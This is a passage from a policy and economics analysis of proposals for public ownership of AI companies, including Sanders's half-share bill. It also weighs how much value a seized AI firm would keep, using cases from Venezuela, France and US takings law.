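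The bill also taxes every later issue of shares, including shares that a company gives its staff, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. For each new share it issued, the company would have to give the Treasury another for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the Treasury, and sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center worth what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion. The Treasury has $55 billion and the new investors have $10 billion, which leaves $45 billion for the original private owners, who had $50 billion before. They would break even only if the data center were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

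So the first tax takes half the value of what investors have already built, and the later ones discourage them from building more, much as a government that takes the quasi-rent from one oil well loses investment in the next. A company could avoid the later taxes by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but that is harder for a developer still losing money.

### Who would vote the shares

Seven commissioners would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose as many directors of each company as those votes allowed. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

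Under the bill, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not profit. The fund's directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of the company's financial interests. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his office, Sanders said that Americans must be able to slow AI down. Slowing it down would probably reduce the fund's income. A government that wanted only money could have asked for non-voting shares, so the bill is about control as well as sharing the wealth.

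Half of the votes is enough to block a decision but not to pass one. In practice it would often give control, since many small shareholders never vote. The stake would carry less power if founders could keep the important votes, as they do at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no right to any profit. A separate trust, also with no right to profit, elects most of the board. The bill addresses this by taking half of each class of shares, which would presumably include the founders' share and the trust's. A state that instead acquired 5 percent of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would get only about 2.5 percent of the general vote.

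### A thousand dollars each

Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's share prices, and that paying out 5 percent a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people.

It is less clear where the cash would come from. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. The fund would own half of the companies' shares, so they would have to distribute $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. Nvidia is earning about $261 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. If it paid out all of that, the fund's half would come to about $384 a person. Anthropic and OpenAI are making operating losses and would have trouble paying any dividends. Congress would also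 have to approve the payout each year, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending checks.

A profit tax could eventually raise the same sum. If a company pays a quarter of its profit in tax and the state owns half of what remains, the state gets 62.5 percent in total, which is less than Norway takes from oil. But shares would suit a government that doesn't want to wait, because a profit tax would collect little from Anthropic today, while half of its shares would be worth about $1.1 trillion at early December prices. But the government could turn those shares into cash only by selling them, which would defeat the purpose of holding the votes.

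Sanders's office also says that if the companies lost value, they, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is partly true, because the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares and so could not lose a purchase price. But the public would own half of each company and so would bear half of any fall in its value.

### Is human knowledge like oil?

In his legal text, Sanders describes AI as a public resource. He attributes its value to the books, songs, computer code, research and conversations that people have produced over generations, and accuses a small number of oligarchs of essentially stealing creative work. His argument resembles Mexico's constitutional claim to its subsoil. If the nation already owns the resource, a government that takes half of the companies can claim to be collecting what they owe.

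The comparison has some weaknesses. Pumping oil depletes it, but training a model on a book leaves the book available to others. Any profits the developers make will also owe much to chips, engineers and risky investment. The payments would go only to Americans, so writers in Lagos and Berlin would get nothing for their contributions, and an American novelist would get no more than a newborn baby. If the complaint is that developers used people's work without permission, paying those people would address it more directly.

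Alaska, which the bill cites as a precedent, already owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, its largest oil field, and leased it to oil companies rather than taking half of the companies. The state saves part of its royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend. The dividend has varied widely, from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The first payment that Sanders promises would be about as large as Alaska's most recent one.

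### Offers from OpenAI and the White House

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar proposal before Sanders did. He first suggested in 2025 that AI companies give shares to the government, according to Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts*. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. The fund could pay its returns directly to people, including those with no investments of their own, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

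By July Altman was suggesting a 5 percent stake in each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. If the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent of their shares, the fund would hold $700 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent, each person would receive about $100.

Altman had asked to meet Sanders, and they met in early June. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* relays an account that Altman supported the general principle but not a 50 percent stake. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had not committed to any of the main points. A 5 percent stake is a rather different proposal from a 50 percent one, since it would share some of the income and leave the companies' managers in charge.

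President Donald Trump took up the idea that same week, telling reporters on 5 June that the public could become partners in the AI revolution. When they pointed out that Sanders had proposed something similar, he said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on some economic questions. His reason was partly political. Semafor reported him saying that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better".

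Trump's advisers disagreed about where to put the shares. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Shares in a child's account belong to the child, so the treasury would get no income from them, whereas a sovereign fund could give the government both income and votes.

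No decision followed. Trump had said AI executives would come to the White House to discuss the idea, but Semafor reported later in June that the meeting seemed never to have happened. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. Most of the industry apart from OpenAI was reluctant.

Part of Bessent's idea survives in charitable gifts. SpaceX, which also develops AI, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, will give two shares to every active Trump Account, according to Revell's *Trump Accounts explained* (2026). The government contributes $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Bessent said in November that one of Anthropic's founders would also make a large gift, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). The program's total had passed $9 billion at the start of December,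 according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.1 percent of the fund Sanders wants, and the gifts give the state no stake in any AI company.

### Anthropic's own fund

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. This would share the income from AI without changing who owns the companies.

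In October Anthropic also announced its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Under the terms in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to the fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline. If Anthropic tripled in value, the total could reach 13 percent (four additions) if each step is half of the original baseline, or 9 percent (two additions) if each step is 50 percent above the last. At the price of the initial public offering, the first 5 percent was worth about $75 billion.

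The fund is a limited liability company that belongs entirely to Anthropic, so the public would not own any of it. It might give to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Pollard and Grantham-Philips explain that this legal form allows payments to individuals that an ordinary charity could not make. It also requires less disclosure, and unlike a foundation, the fund does not have to spend at least 5 percent of its assets each year. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

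Critics focused on who would be in charge. Gary Marcus, a longtime AI commentator, accused Anthropic of trying to win public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, called the announcement a statement of intent. Anthropic had promised more details on how the fund would work, but after the company went public in November, Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, still described the 5 percent as a plan. Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

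The timing of the pledge suggests that Anthropic was thinking about its reputation. Rao (2026) notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company was preparing to sell shares while the public was becoming more hostile to AI. Fear of being forced to give up 50 percent would also be a good reason to offer 5 percent voluntarily, whatever else the founders hope to achieve.

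### Nationalizing AI firms if they fail

A proposal from August 2026 goes further than Sanders's bill but starts from the opposite expectation about profits. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits because training is expensive and they face competition from free models. Under their proposal, the government would take over the companies if investors gave up on them, because so many people use their products.

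Schneier and his co-author would split each company in two. Congress would oversee the research side, as it does the national laboratories. The data centers would become something like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Staff would receive civil service pay, and executives and investors would get no golden parachute. The models could then be open to public scrutiny and free of advertising, and the government could avoid paying for rival training runs that largely duplicate one another.

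This would be a rescue rather than an attempt to capture rent, and it would probably cost the government a great deal. OpenAI's operating losses are running at more than $40 billion a year, over a fifth of the $200 billion that Schneier and his co-author say Congress spends on research and development. Lower salaries and fewer training runs would reduce the cost, though perhaps not by enough.

Readers of Schneier's blog objected that someone would buy the useful parts of a bankrupt AI company anyway, and that a government with a large deficit should not pay for the industry's mistakes. Others did not trust the current administration to run the companies for the public good. The essay's best answer to the first objection is that a private buyer would also need to make a profit, and that this need had changed both companies' priorities. But investors have shown little sign of rejecting Anthropic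 since August, and its share sale in November was the largest on record.

### What each proposal would transfer

The proposals differ more in what would change hands than in their stated aims.

| Proposal | Main stated aims | What would change hands | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Sharing, control, safety | Half of the shares and votes, by law | Introduced, not passed |
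| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Sharing | Investment returns | A proposal |
| Altman's 5 percent stakes | Sharing | A little income, few votes | No agreement announced |
| Trump's partnership | Sharing, public support for AI | Undecided | No published plan |
| Amodei's tax | Sharing | Income only | A suggestion |
| Anthropic's fund | Sharing | At least 5 percent of the shares, to a company that Anthropic owns | Announced, subject to stockholders' approval |
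| Schneier and his co-author's plan | Public service, safety | The whole firm | Depends on a market failure |

Nobody in the table mainly wants money for the ordinary budget. Sanders comes closest, because his fund could pay for health care and schools. The fiscal motive may become stronger if AI reduces revenue from taxes on wages, but for now politicians are promising the money to citizens.

National security is not a leading aim of any of these proposals either, although it is the reason for many of the stakes Washington already holds in other industries. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, that the Trump administration has interests in about 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Other governments have also invested in AI companies without seizing them. According to the Congressional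 Research Service, China has done so for more than a decade through state-backed venture funds, often in return for a say in the companies' decisions, and Britain started a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic companies and depend less on foreign ones.

### The case against public ownership

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan hours before Trump spoke favorably about public stakes. Sacks warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of companies and government, and that the country could end up with a Chinese-style system for scoring citizens' behavior. A government that could direct the most capable AI models would have a powerful tool for watching people.

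Sanders's bill includes some protections against this. The commissioners would serve fixed terms and have to publish their votes every quarter, and they could not use the fund's shares to coordinate competing companies. But if one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write every list of candidates, and the limit of four commissioners per party would be the main obstacle to political control. Sacks's objection is much weaker against a small stake without a board seat.

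Lichtenberg objects that a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars is really a bailout. This would be a good argument against buying the shares, as Washington did when it paid $8.9 billion for 10 percent of Intel. It is a weaker argument against taking shares for nothing, as Sanders would, or accepting them as a gift, as Altman suggests. Sanders's bill also forbids the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. But that clause covers only the fund's own money, and Congress might use other money to rescue a company whose dividends paid for voters' annual checks.

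Opponents could also go to court. The Congressional Research Service expects that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality.

### How much public support there is

Many Americans worry about AI, but we can't infer from this how many want to own it. Hajdari cites a 2025 poll by Harvard's Institute of Politics in which about 70 percent of college students saw AI as a threat to their future jobs. The poll question was about jobs, and the students were younger and better educated than voters as a whole. Someone who fears losing a job might prefer a ban, a tax or a retraining program to owning shares. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticizes technology companies, responded to similar worries by calling for a halt to new data centers until their owners paid for their own electricity and water.

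Lichtenberg reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, had spent six months telling other executives that the government would nationalize their companies. Karp thinks they are making this more likely by boasting that AI has let them fire large numbers of people, sometimes when the real reason was that they were losing to a competitor. His prediction is not a reliable forecast, because he was trying to change those executives' behavior, but it shows that some in the industry expect anger over jobs to become a demand for ownership.

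So far, most members of Congress have not supported that demand. If Congress does not pass Sanders's bill before 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. Sanders and Trump have agreed only that the public should get a share of AI's gains, and Trump has not said how large that share should be or whether companies could refuse.

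## Would an AI firm keep its value after a seizure?

A government that seized an AI company for its income would need that income to continue afterward. A seized oil company can usually keep earning for a while, because the oil stays in the ground and buyers rarely care who pumps it. But much of an AI company's value lies in models that become outdated within months and in people who can resign.

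### What a state could hold

| Part of an AI firm | Nearest equivalent in oil | Could a state hold it? | How long it would stay valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power connections | The field and its pipelines | Yes | Decades |
| Chips | Pumps and rigs | Yes | Roughly five years |
| Trained models | None | Yes, but others may have copies | Months to two years at the top of the market |
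| Staff | Engineers and geologists | No | As long as they choose to stay |
| Customers and brand | Long-term buyers | Only in part | Until contracts end or a competitor does better |
| Fresh capital | The same | No, the state would have to supply it | Each new model needs more |

Chips lose their value long before they break, because newer chips outperform them. The large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. These accounting lifetimes are only a rough guide, since an old chip can still earn good money when computing power is scarce and even a fairly new one might not during a glut.

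A trained model is a file. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A state could seize it easily but would struggle to prove that nobody else had a copy. The model would also become outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in April 2025, by which time several companies offered better models for less money.

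The state could not own the firm's staff, who could quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A government would probably keep more employees if it left pay and managers alone than if it imposed civil service salaries.

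Customers can leave almost as easily. A business that buys AI through a cloud service can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, and foreign customers might not want to send confidential documents to a firm owned by the US government. Private investors would also hesitate to put money into a company whose previous investors had just lost theirs. The treasury would then have to pay for each new model out of the income it had seized the firm to get.

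### How quickly the income would fade

Let *F* be next year's income, *r* the discount rate and *d* the share by which income falls each year. Then:

present value = *F* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, an oil field whose income declines by 5 percent a year is worth *F*/0.15, or about 6.7*F*. An asset whose income halves each year without new investment is worth *F*/0.60, or about 1.7*F*. Its owner collects 91 percent of that value in the first three years, compared with 36 percent for the oil field.

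The halving is an assumption, because no leading developer has stopped improving its models, so there is no data on how long customers would stay. But one unpopular release stalled OpenAI's revenue, so a developer that released nothing new would probably do much worse.

In the earlier illustration of Anthropic's finances, an owner that stopped developing models would collect a surplus of $6.5 billion a quarter, or $26 billion in the first year. If the annual surplus then halved every year, it would be worth about $43 billion, or 2 percent of the company's market value in early December.

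This changes the choice between taxing and seizing. Suppose an oil field will earn 100 next year and decline by 5 percent a year whoever owns it. The whole income is worth 667 and a 50 percent tax on it is worth 333, so the state could gain up to 333 by seizing the field, before compensation and penalties. Now suppose an AI firm would earn 100 every year as long as it kept investing. A 50 percent tax on it is worth 500. A state that seized the firm and stopped all research might double the first year's income to 200, but if income then halved every year, the firm would be worth only 333 to the state. That is 167 less than the tax, even if the state paid the owners nothing.

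That result depends on the government's patience. At discount rates above about 17 percent, the quick 200 from seizing the firm is worth more than the tax. Rapid decay in the firm's value therefore does little to protect it from a leader who expects to lose office next year.

### What would make the income last longer

The table applies the same formula to other sources of income. All the rates of change are illustrative.

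| Source of income | Yearly change | Value at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, without new investment | −50% | 1.7*F* |
| Chips already in place | −25% | 2.9*F* |
| A leading model, if progress slows | −20% | 3.3*F* |
| An oil field | −5% | 6.7*F* |
| Data center sites, after paying for new chips | −3% | 7.7*F* |
| AI that does most of its own research, after paying for computing | +3% | 14.3*F* |

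If progress slowed, customers would have less reason to switch, so a seized firm's income would fall more slowly. In the example above, seizure yields more than the tax if that income falls by less than 30 percent a year. But slower progress would also give competitors and free models time to catch up, which could destroy the rent.

If computing power became the main source of rent, a state could hold most of the assets that produced it. The chips would still need replacing every few years, which would reduce *F*, but a site with permits and a large power connection could stay scarce for decades.

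The biggest change would come if AI did most of the research. A state that seized the chips and the model would then have most of the firm's research capacity, so losing the human experts would do much less damage. Departing employees might still take a copy of the model, and competitors would also have AI that could do research. But such AI could probably do a lot of other well-paid work, so the firm's profits might peak just as it became easier to run without its original staff.

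### Venezuela's oil company after the dismissals

Late in 2002 the managers of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, joined a national strike against President Hugo Chávez. Output fell from 3 million barrels a day to 150,000, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2014). In early 2003 the government got rid of more than 18,000 of PDVSA's 33,000 employees, many of them highly skilled, according to *The Oil Industry Won’t Save Venezuela*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

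Most of the immediate loss of output came from the strike and did not last. Six weeks after the strike ended, PDVSA said it was producing about 3 million barrels a day, compared with 3.1 million before (Los Angeles Times, *Venezuelan Oil Output Close to Normal After Strike*, 2003). But the company had good reason to reassure its customers, and three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On* reported that production still hadn't recovered. According to Hart Energy, PDVSA brought in retired employees, students and soldiers, and hired 5,000 people on probation. It also pumped more from young eastern fields to make up for old western ones that the shutdown had damaged.

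Output fell by an average of just over 2 percent a year from its level before the strike, to 2.3 million barrels a day in January 2016. It then fell by about 22 percent a year, to 1.1 million in January 2019. The dismissals alone probably did not cause the collapse, because the worst of it came thirteen years after them.

Underinvestment caused some of the damage. According to CSIS, the government used PDVSA to fund social programs while the company's workforce grew to 150,000, and contract changes and expropriations discouraged investment even when oil was expensive. A 2016 assessment from the Baker Institute lists the loss of experts in 2003, excessive withdrawals of cash from the company, and economic distortions that raised its costs.

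Falling oil prices explain part of the timing of the decline in Venezuela's output. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, reports that the price of Venezuelan oil fell by 66 percent between 2012 and 2016, which left PDVSA short of money for repairs. But output kept falling after the price began to recover in 2017, so low prices cannot explain the later decline.

US financial sanctions on Venezuela began in August 2017 and oil sanctions in January 2019. In *Sanctions and Oil Production*, Rodríguez (2022) compared monthly output from 2008 to 2020 at Orinoco Belt companies that had been able to borrow abroad with output at those that had not, and attributed about half of the fall in output at the companies that had used foreign credit to sanctions. Other economists think the sanctions did much less harm, because the industry was already in decline and severe power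 cuts began soon after the oil sanctions.

The effect of losing the experts is the hardest to isolate. Until 2017, most of the decline in output occurred in fields that PDVSA ran alone, while output in the Orinoco, where foreign companies were partners in most projects, stayed roughly flat. This suggests that expertise mattered, but the foreign partners also brought money and many of PDVSA's own fields were older, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effects of investment and geology.

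The engineers Chávez dismissed from PDVSA took their skills to competitors. Hundreds went to Colombia, according to WRVO (2011), and BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports that Venezuelans helped Canada become the world's largest producer of heavy crude. Venezuela still sold a lot of oil for more than a decade afterwards. An AI developer that lost half its researchers would still have its current model, but the companies that hired those researchers could soon be selling a better one.

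### France's electronics groups

In 1982 France's new Socialist government nationalized several large industrial groups and went on investing in them. They included CGE, which made telephone and electrical equipment, and the electronics company Thomson. The government also took over the computer maker Bull. It wanted the groups to support employment, investment and research, not to capture rent, but the case is still an example of a state taking over firms that depended on changing technology.

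*Rapport d'information sur le contrôle des entreprises publiques* (Blin, Chamant and colleagues, 1985) reviewed the results for the French Senate's finance committee. The table gives the report's figures for annual profit or loss and new state capital, in millions of francs. A dollar was worth about 8.7 francs in 1984.

| Group | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | State capital, 1982–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
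| CGE | 557 | 586 | 638 | 662 | 797 | 150 |
| Thomson | 502 | −170 | −2,208 | −1,251 | −35 | 3,850 |
| Bull | 180 | −449 | −1,351 | −625 | −489 | 3,500 |

The Senate's majority opposed the nationalizations, and the figures do not prove that state ownership caused the losses. Thomson and Bull were already losing money in 1981, and their new managers had a reason to book as many losses as possible early and then take credit for the recovery. Thomson's recovery was also weaker than it looked. Blin and colleagues calculate that its 1984 result would have been about 500 million francs worse if the state had not taken on part of the losses from the company's telephone business.

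Bull's experience is the most relevant to AI, because much of its technology came from an American partner, Honeywell, which owned 47 percent of Bull's main operating company. The nationalization of Saint-Gobain gave Honeywell the legal right to end the partnership. Bull paid 1,026 million francs for most of Honeywell's stake and agreed to pay about $160 million by 1987, mainly for licenses it had previously used for free. The two deals cost about 2.5 billion francs in total, compared with the 3.5 billion the state put into Bull over four years.

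The government also made Saint-Gobain leave the computer business, which ended a planned alliance between Bull and the Italian company Olivetti. The French sold most of their Olivetti shares back to the company in 1983 at 3,000 lire each. Weeks later the American telephone company AT&T agreed to buy new shares at 4,300 lire. Olivetti's profit more than tripled between 1982 and 1984.

Other foreign partners were also wary of the French state. The American chipmaker Harris refused to stay in a joint venture with the defense and electronics company Matra if the state would indirectly control the venture. Matra and Harris each took 49.9 percent, and individuals from Matra's management held the remaining 0.2 percent.

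Bull, however, kept spending about 10 percent of its revenue on research, with growing state support, and its losses shrank. CGE made a profit every year, kept a good deal of independence from the government and had a captive market in the French telephone network. A state can therefore preserve a technology firm's income when the state is also the main customer. In a debate in the Assemblée nationale, a government speaker cited CGE's export contracts and Thomson's sale of a military communications system to what he called the most modern army in the world.

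Bull never became a lasting source of income for the state. It lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990, more than half of it from a restructuring charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Groupe Bull SA* (1991). Industry minister Roger Fauroux, who had led Saint-Gobain when it controlled Bull, told parliament that only the state could supply the capital Bull needed, Tech Monitor reported. In 1993 a new government put Bull and Thomson on its list of companies to privatize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Plan to Privatize Banks, Other State Firms*.

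### Does changing technology protect the owner?

A government that seizes a factory may still need the former owner to design the factory's next product. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined whether this dependence protects manufacturers from the obsolescing bargain that had weakened mining and oil companies.

The study covered 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturing companies in 49 developing countries. Host governments often pressed foreign companies to share ownership with local partners, so Kobrin treated the American parent's share as a sign of its bargaining power. His statistical method accounted for the 100 percent limit on ownership. A third of the observations came from Brazil and Mexico, but controlling for them separately did not change the main findings.

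Kobrin found that relative bargaining power helped explain who owned what, but that manufacturers had no built-in tendency to lose bargaining power to governments as mining companies had. Governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory depended little on the company's international network. Where technology kept changing, the company's position weakened very slowly and might even improve. Kobrin notes that oil companies also regained some power when production moved into deep water and needed more advanced methods.

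This is good evidence that new technology helps an investor, but ownership share is only an indirect measure of the risk of seizure, and comparing subsidiaries doesn't show how a single bargain changes over time. More importantly, Mexico could seize an American company's factory but not its laboratory in Ohio, while the US government could seize both. Changing technology should therefore protect an American AI firm much better from foreign governments than from Washington. Its protection from Washington would depend more on its researchers' freedom to resign.

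### Could an AI firm move abroad?

A firm that expected a seizure might try to leave first. The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the Sanders bill could drive AI companies offshore because the industry is so mobile. He added that the bill would reduce the market values that its promised revenue depends on.

Engineers could copy an AI firm's model to another country in hours, and researchers could follow within months if they got visas. A data center cannot move. Its owner could ship the chips inside it, but might need an export license.

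The U.S. Senate text of the Sanders bill would still treat a company that merged into a foreign one as American if managers ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its employees, payroll, assets or income remained there. This would apply even if its old shareholders no longer held most of the stock. The bill exempts companies that already do substantial business in their new home country. The rules also would not stop researchers from resigning and founding a new company in London, because that company would not have acquired the old one.

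The new company would probably need American-designed chips, and the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. It could do the same to a country that took in a relocated developer, although restricting sales to an ally such as Britain would also hurt Nvidia and reduce US tax revenue. The company would also need power. A large AI data center can need several hundred megawatts, and in many countries a connection of that size takes years to get. Gulf states with cheap gas and plenty of capital might offer one sooner, but they also depend on American chips.

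Data centers make AI firms easier targets for seizure than earlier software companies were. A software company's main assets in 1995 were its code and its programmers, so a government that occupied its offices would have gained little of lasting value. Occupying a large AI data center today would give a government billions of dollars' worth of chips, which it could rent out regardless of who wrote the software. Cloud companies own many of these data centers, so they may be easier targets than the developers that rent computing power from them.

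But the owners of data centers have to buy new chips every few years, and each time they can install them in another country. Like Imperial Oil at Cold Lake, they can build in stages. Their threat to invest elsewhere in the future is therefore more credible than a threat to move the whole firm. A government that seized the existing data centers could soon have outdated chips and nobody willing to pay for new ones.

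## Must the state pay, and does paying cancel the gain?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the state pays little or nothing for the firm. If it pays the full market price, the fiscal case for seizure largely disappears. The share price already reflects the profits investors expect, including any rent, so the former owners receive that rent in cash. The owners of Britain's telegraph companies did so when they sold for twenty times the companies' latest profits.

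### Buying a trillion-dollar firm

Suppose investors expect an AI firm to earn $133 billion a year indefinitely. It pays a quarter of that, about $33 billion, in tax, which leaves $100 billion for its owners. If they want a return of 10 percent, the firm is worth $1 trillion. A state that bought it at that price and ran it equally well would receive an extra $100 billion a year, because it was already collecting the tax. That extra income is worth the $1 trillion the state paid, so the state would gain nothing overall.

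The decision rule for taxing and seizing gives the same result. In that rule, *e* is the share of profit that survives under state management and *t* is the share that the state already taxes. Ownership brings the state an extra (*e* − *t*) × profit, and the owners lose (1 − *t*) × profit. If the state has to make good their loss, then:

net gain = present value of (*e* − 1) × profit

Whatever the tax rate, the state's gain from the purchase depends only on whether it runs the firm better than its owners did. If profit falls to 90 percent of its previous level, the state loses about $13 billion a year, or $133 billion in present value.

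Even if the government can borrow cheaply to buy the company, most of the apparent gain is a reward for taking on risk. If it borrows the $1 trillion at 4 percent, it pays $40 billion a year in interest and expects to receive $100 billion. But investors want 10 percent because the profits may never arrive. If $100 billion is the average of an even chance of $200 billion and an even chance of nothing, taxpayers could end up paying $40 billion a year for a worthless company. The government could earn the same reward for risk by borrowing to buy supermarkets. AI shares do have one special attraction for a treasury, because they would probably do best in a future where AI had reduced the revenue from taxes on wages. But a government can buy that insurance on the stock exchange without forcing anyone to sell.

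A government might also lower a firm's price before buying it by talking about nationalization. According to *Petersen Energía Inversora v. Argentine Republic* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, shares in the Argentine oil company YPF fell sharply in early 2012 on rumors of nationalization. If investors see a 30 percent chance of losing a $1 trillion firm without compensation, they will pay only $700 billion for it, and a state that then buys it at the market price saves $300 billion.

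The threat of seizure lowers a firm's share price only if investors expect the state to underpay. Let *q* be the chance of seizure and *P* the market value of all the shares, and suppose the firm is worth $1 trillion if it isn't seized. If investors trust the state to pay *P* on the day of seizure, then *P* = (1 − *q*) × $1 trillion + *q* × *P*. This gives *P* = $1 trillion for any *q* below 1, so the risk of seizure alone does not lower the price. To keep any such discount out of the compensation, many investment treaties base payment on the firm's value just before the plan to take it became public.

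Paying in bonds can have a similar effect. Suppose the owners receive $1 trillion of twenty-year bonds that pay 4 percent, and inflation then rises until lenders want 12 percent. The bonds would then be worth about $400 billion. Something like this happened to Britain's railway shareholders, who in 1948 received 3 percent stock that the government did not have to repay until 1988. Prices rose more than tenfold between those dates. But owners who expect inflation can sell the bonds at once or ask for more of them, and a government that surprises them will pay higher interest on everything it borrows afterward.

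Finally, the firm might do better than the market expected. Suppose its $1 trillion price reflects one chance in five of being worth $5 trillion and four in five of being worth nothing. A state that buys now will gain $4 trillion or lose $1 trillion, which averages out to zero, while a state that waits until the firm succeeds must pay $5 trillion. A government knows its own plans better than other investors do, so it could buy a firm cheaply and then grant it a monopoly, but the firm's customers would pay for that profit.

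### Taxes and takings

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts normally measure this by the property's market value at the time, according to a case list in Midpage's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). After paying compensation, the government would therefore gain roughly nothing from a lawful taking, as in the example above. A tax requires no compensation, so whether the government gains the whole $7 trillion from S. 4825, Senator Sanders's bill to tax AI companies in shares, depends on whether the bill counts as a tax or a taking.

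The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. To keep prices up, a federal program made raisin handlers set aside part of each crop for the government, 47 percent in one season and 30 percent in the next. The government could sell these raisins or give them away, and growers received any net proceeds. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to take part, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus penalties.

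Eight justices found that the raisin program was a taking. Three of them disagreed with the majority on the remedy because they thought higher raisin prices might already have compensated the growers (Willamette Law Online's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015)). The Court also held that the government could not make growers give up raisins without payment as a condition of selling the rest (SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015)). So Congress probably could not defend a demand for shares merely by calling it a condition of doing business in AI.

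Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished outright appropriation from taxation and regulation, the New York Times reported, and both sides of the AI debate can use that distinction. Law professor Ilya Somin made the critics' case in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Reason, 2026). He argues that if a label were enough, Congress could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. He also points out that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and control is a central part of ownership.

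Somin was writing before Sanders published the bill, which requires companies to issue new shares and forbids them to use existing ones. Two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025), had already argued for this method in *Sharing the Algorithm* because it dilutes the old shares without confiscating them. The economic difference is slight, since the old shares would still lose half of their value and votes. But Roberts wrote in *Horne* that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends, and he accepted that a limit on raisin sales might be lawful even if it cost growers as much as the seizure did. A court that cares about form might therefore be more willing to uphold dilution than confiscation.

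Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells. But in *Horne*, Roberts set that precedent aside, partly because wild oysters had belonged to the state, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. This distinction gives legal weight to Sanders's claim that AI is a public resource. If courts accepted the claim, AI companies would look more like oyster packers than raisin growers. Courts probably would not accept it, because a model also contains a great deal of its developer's own work.

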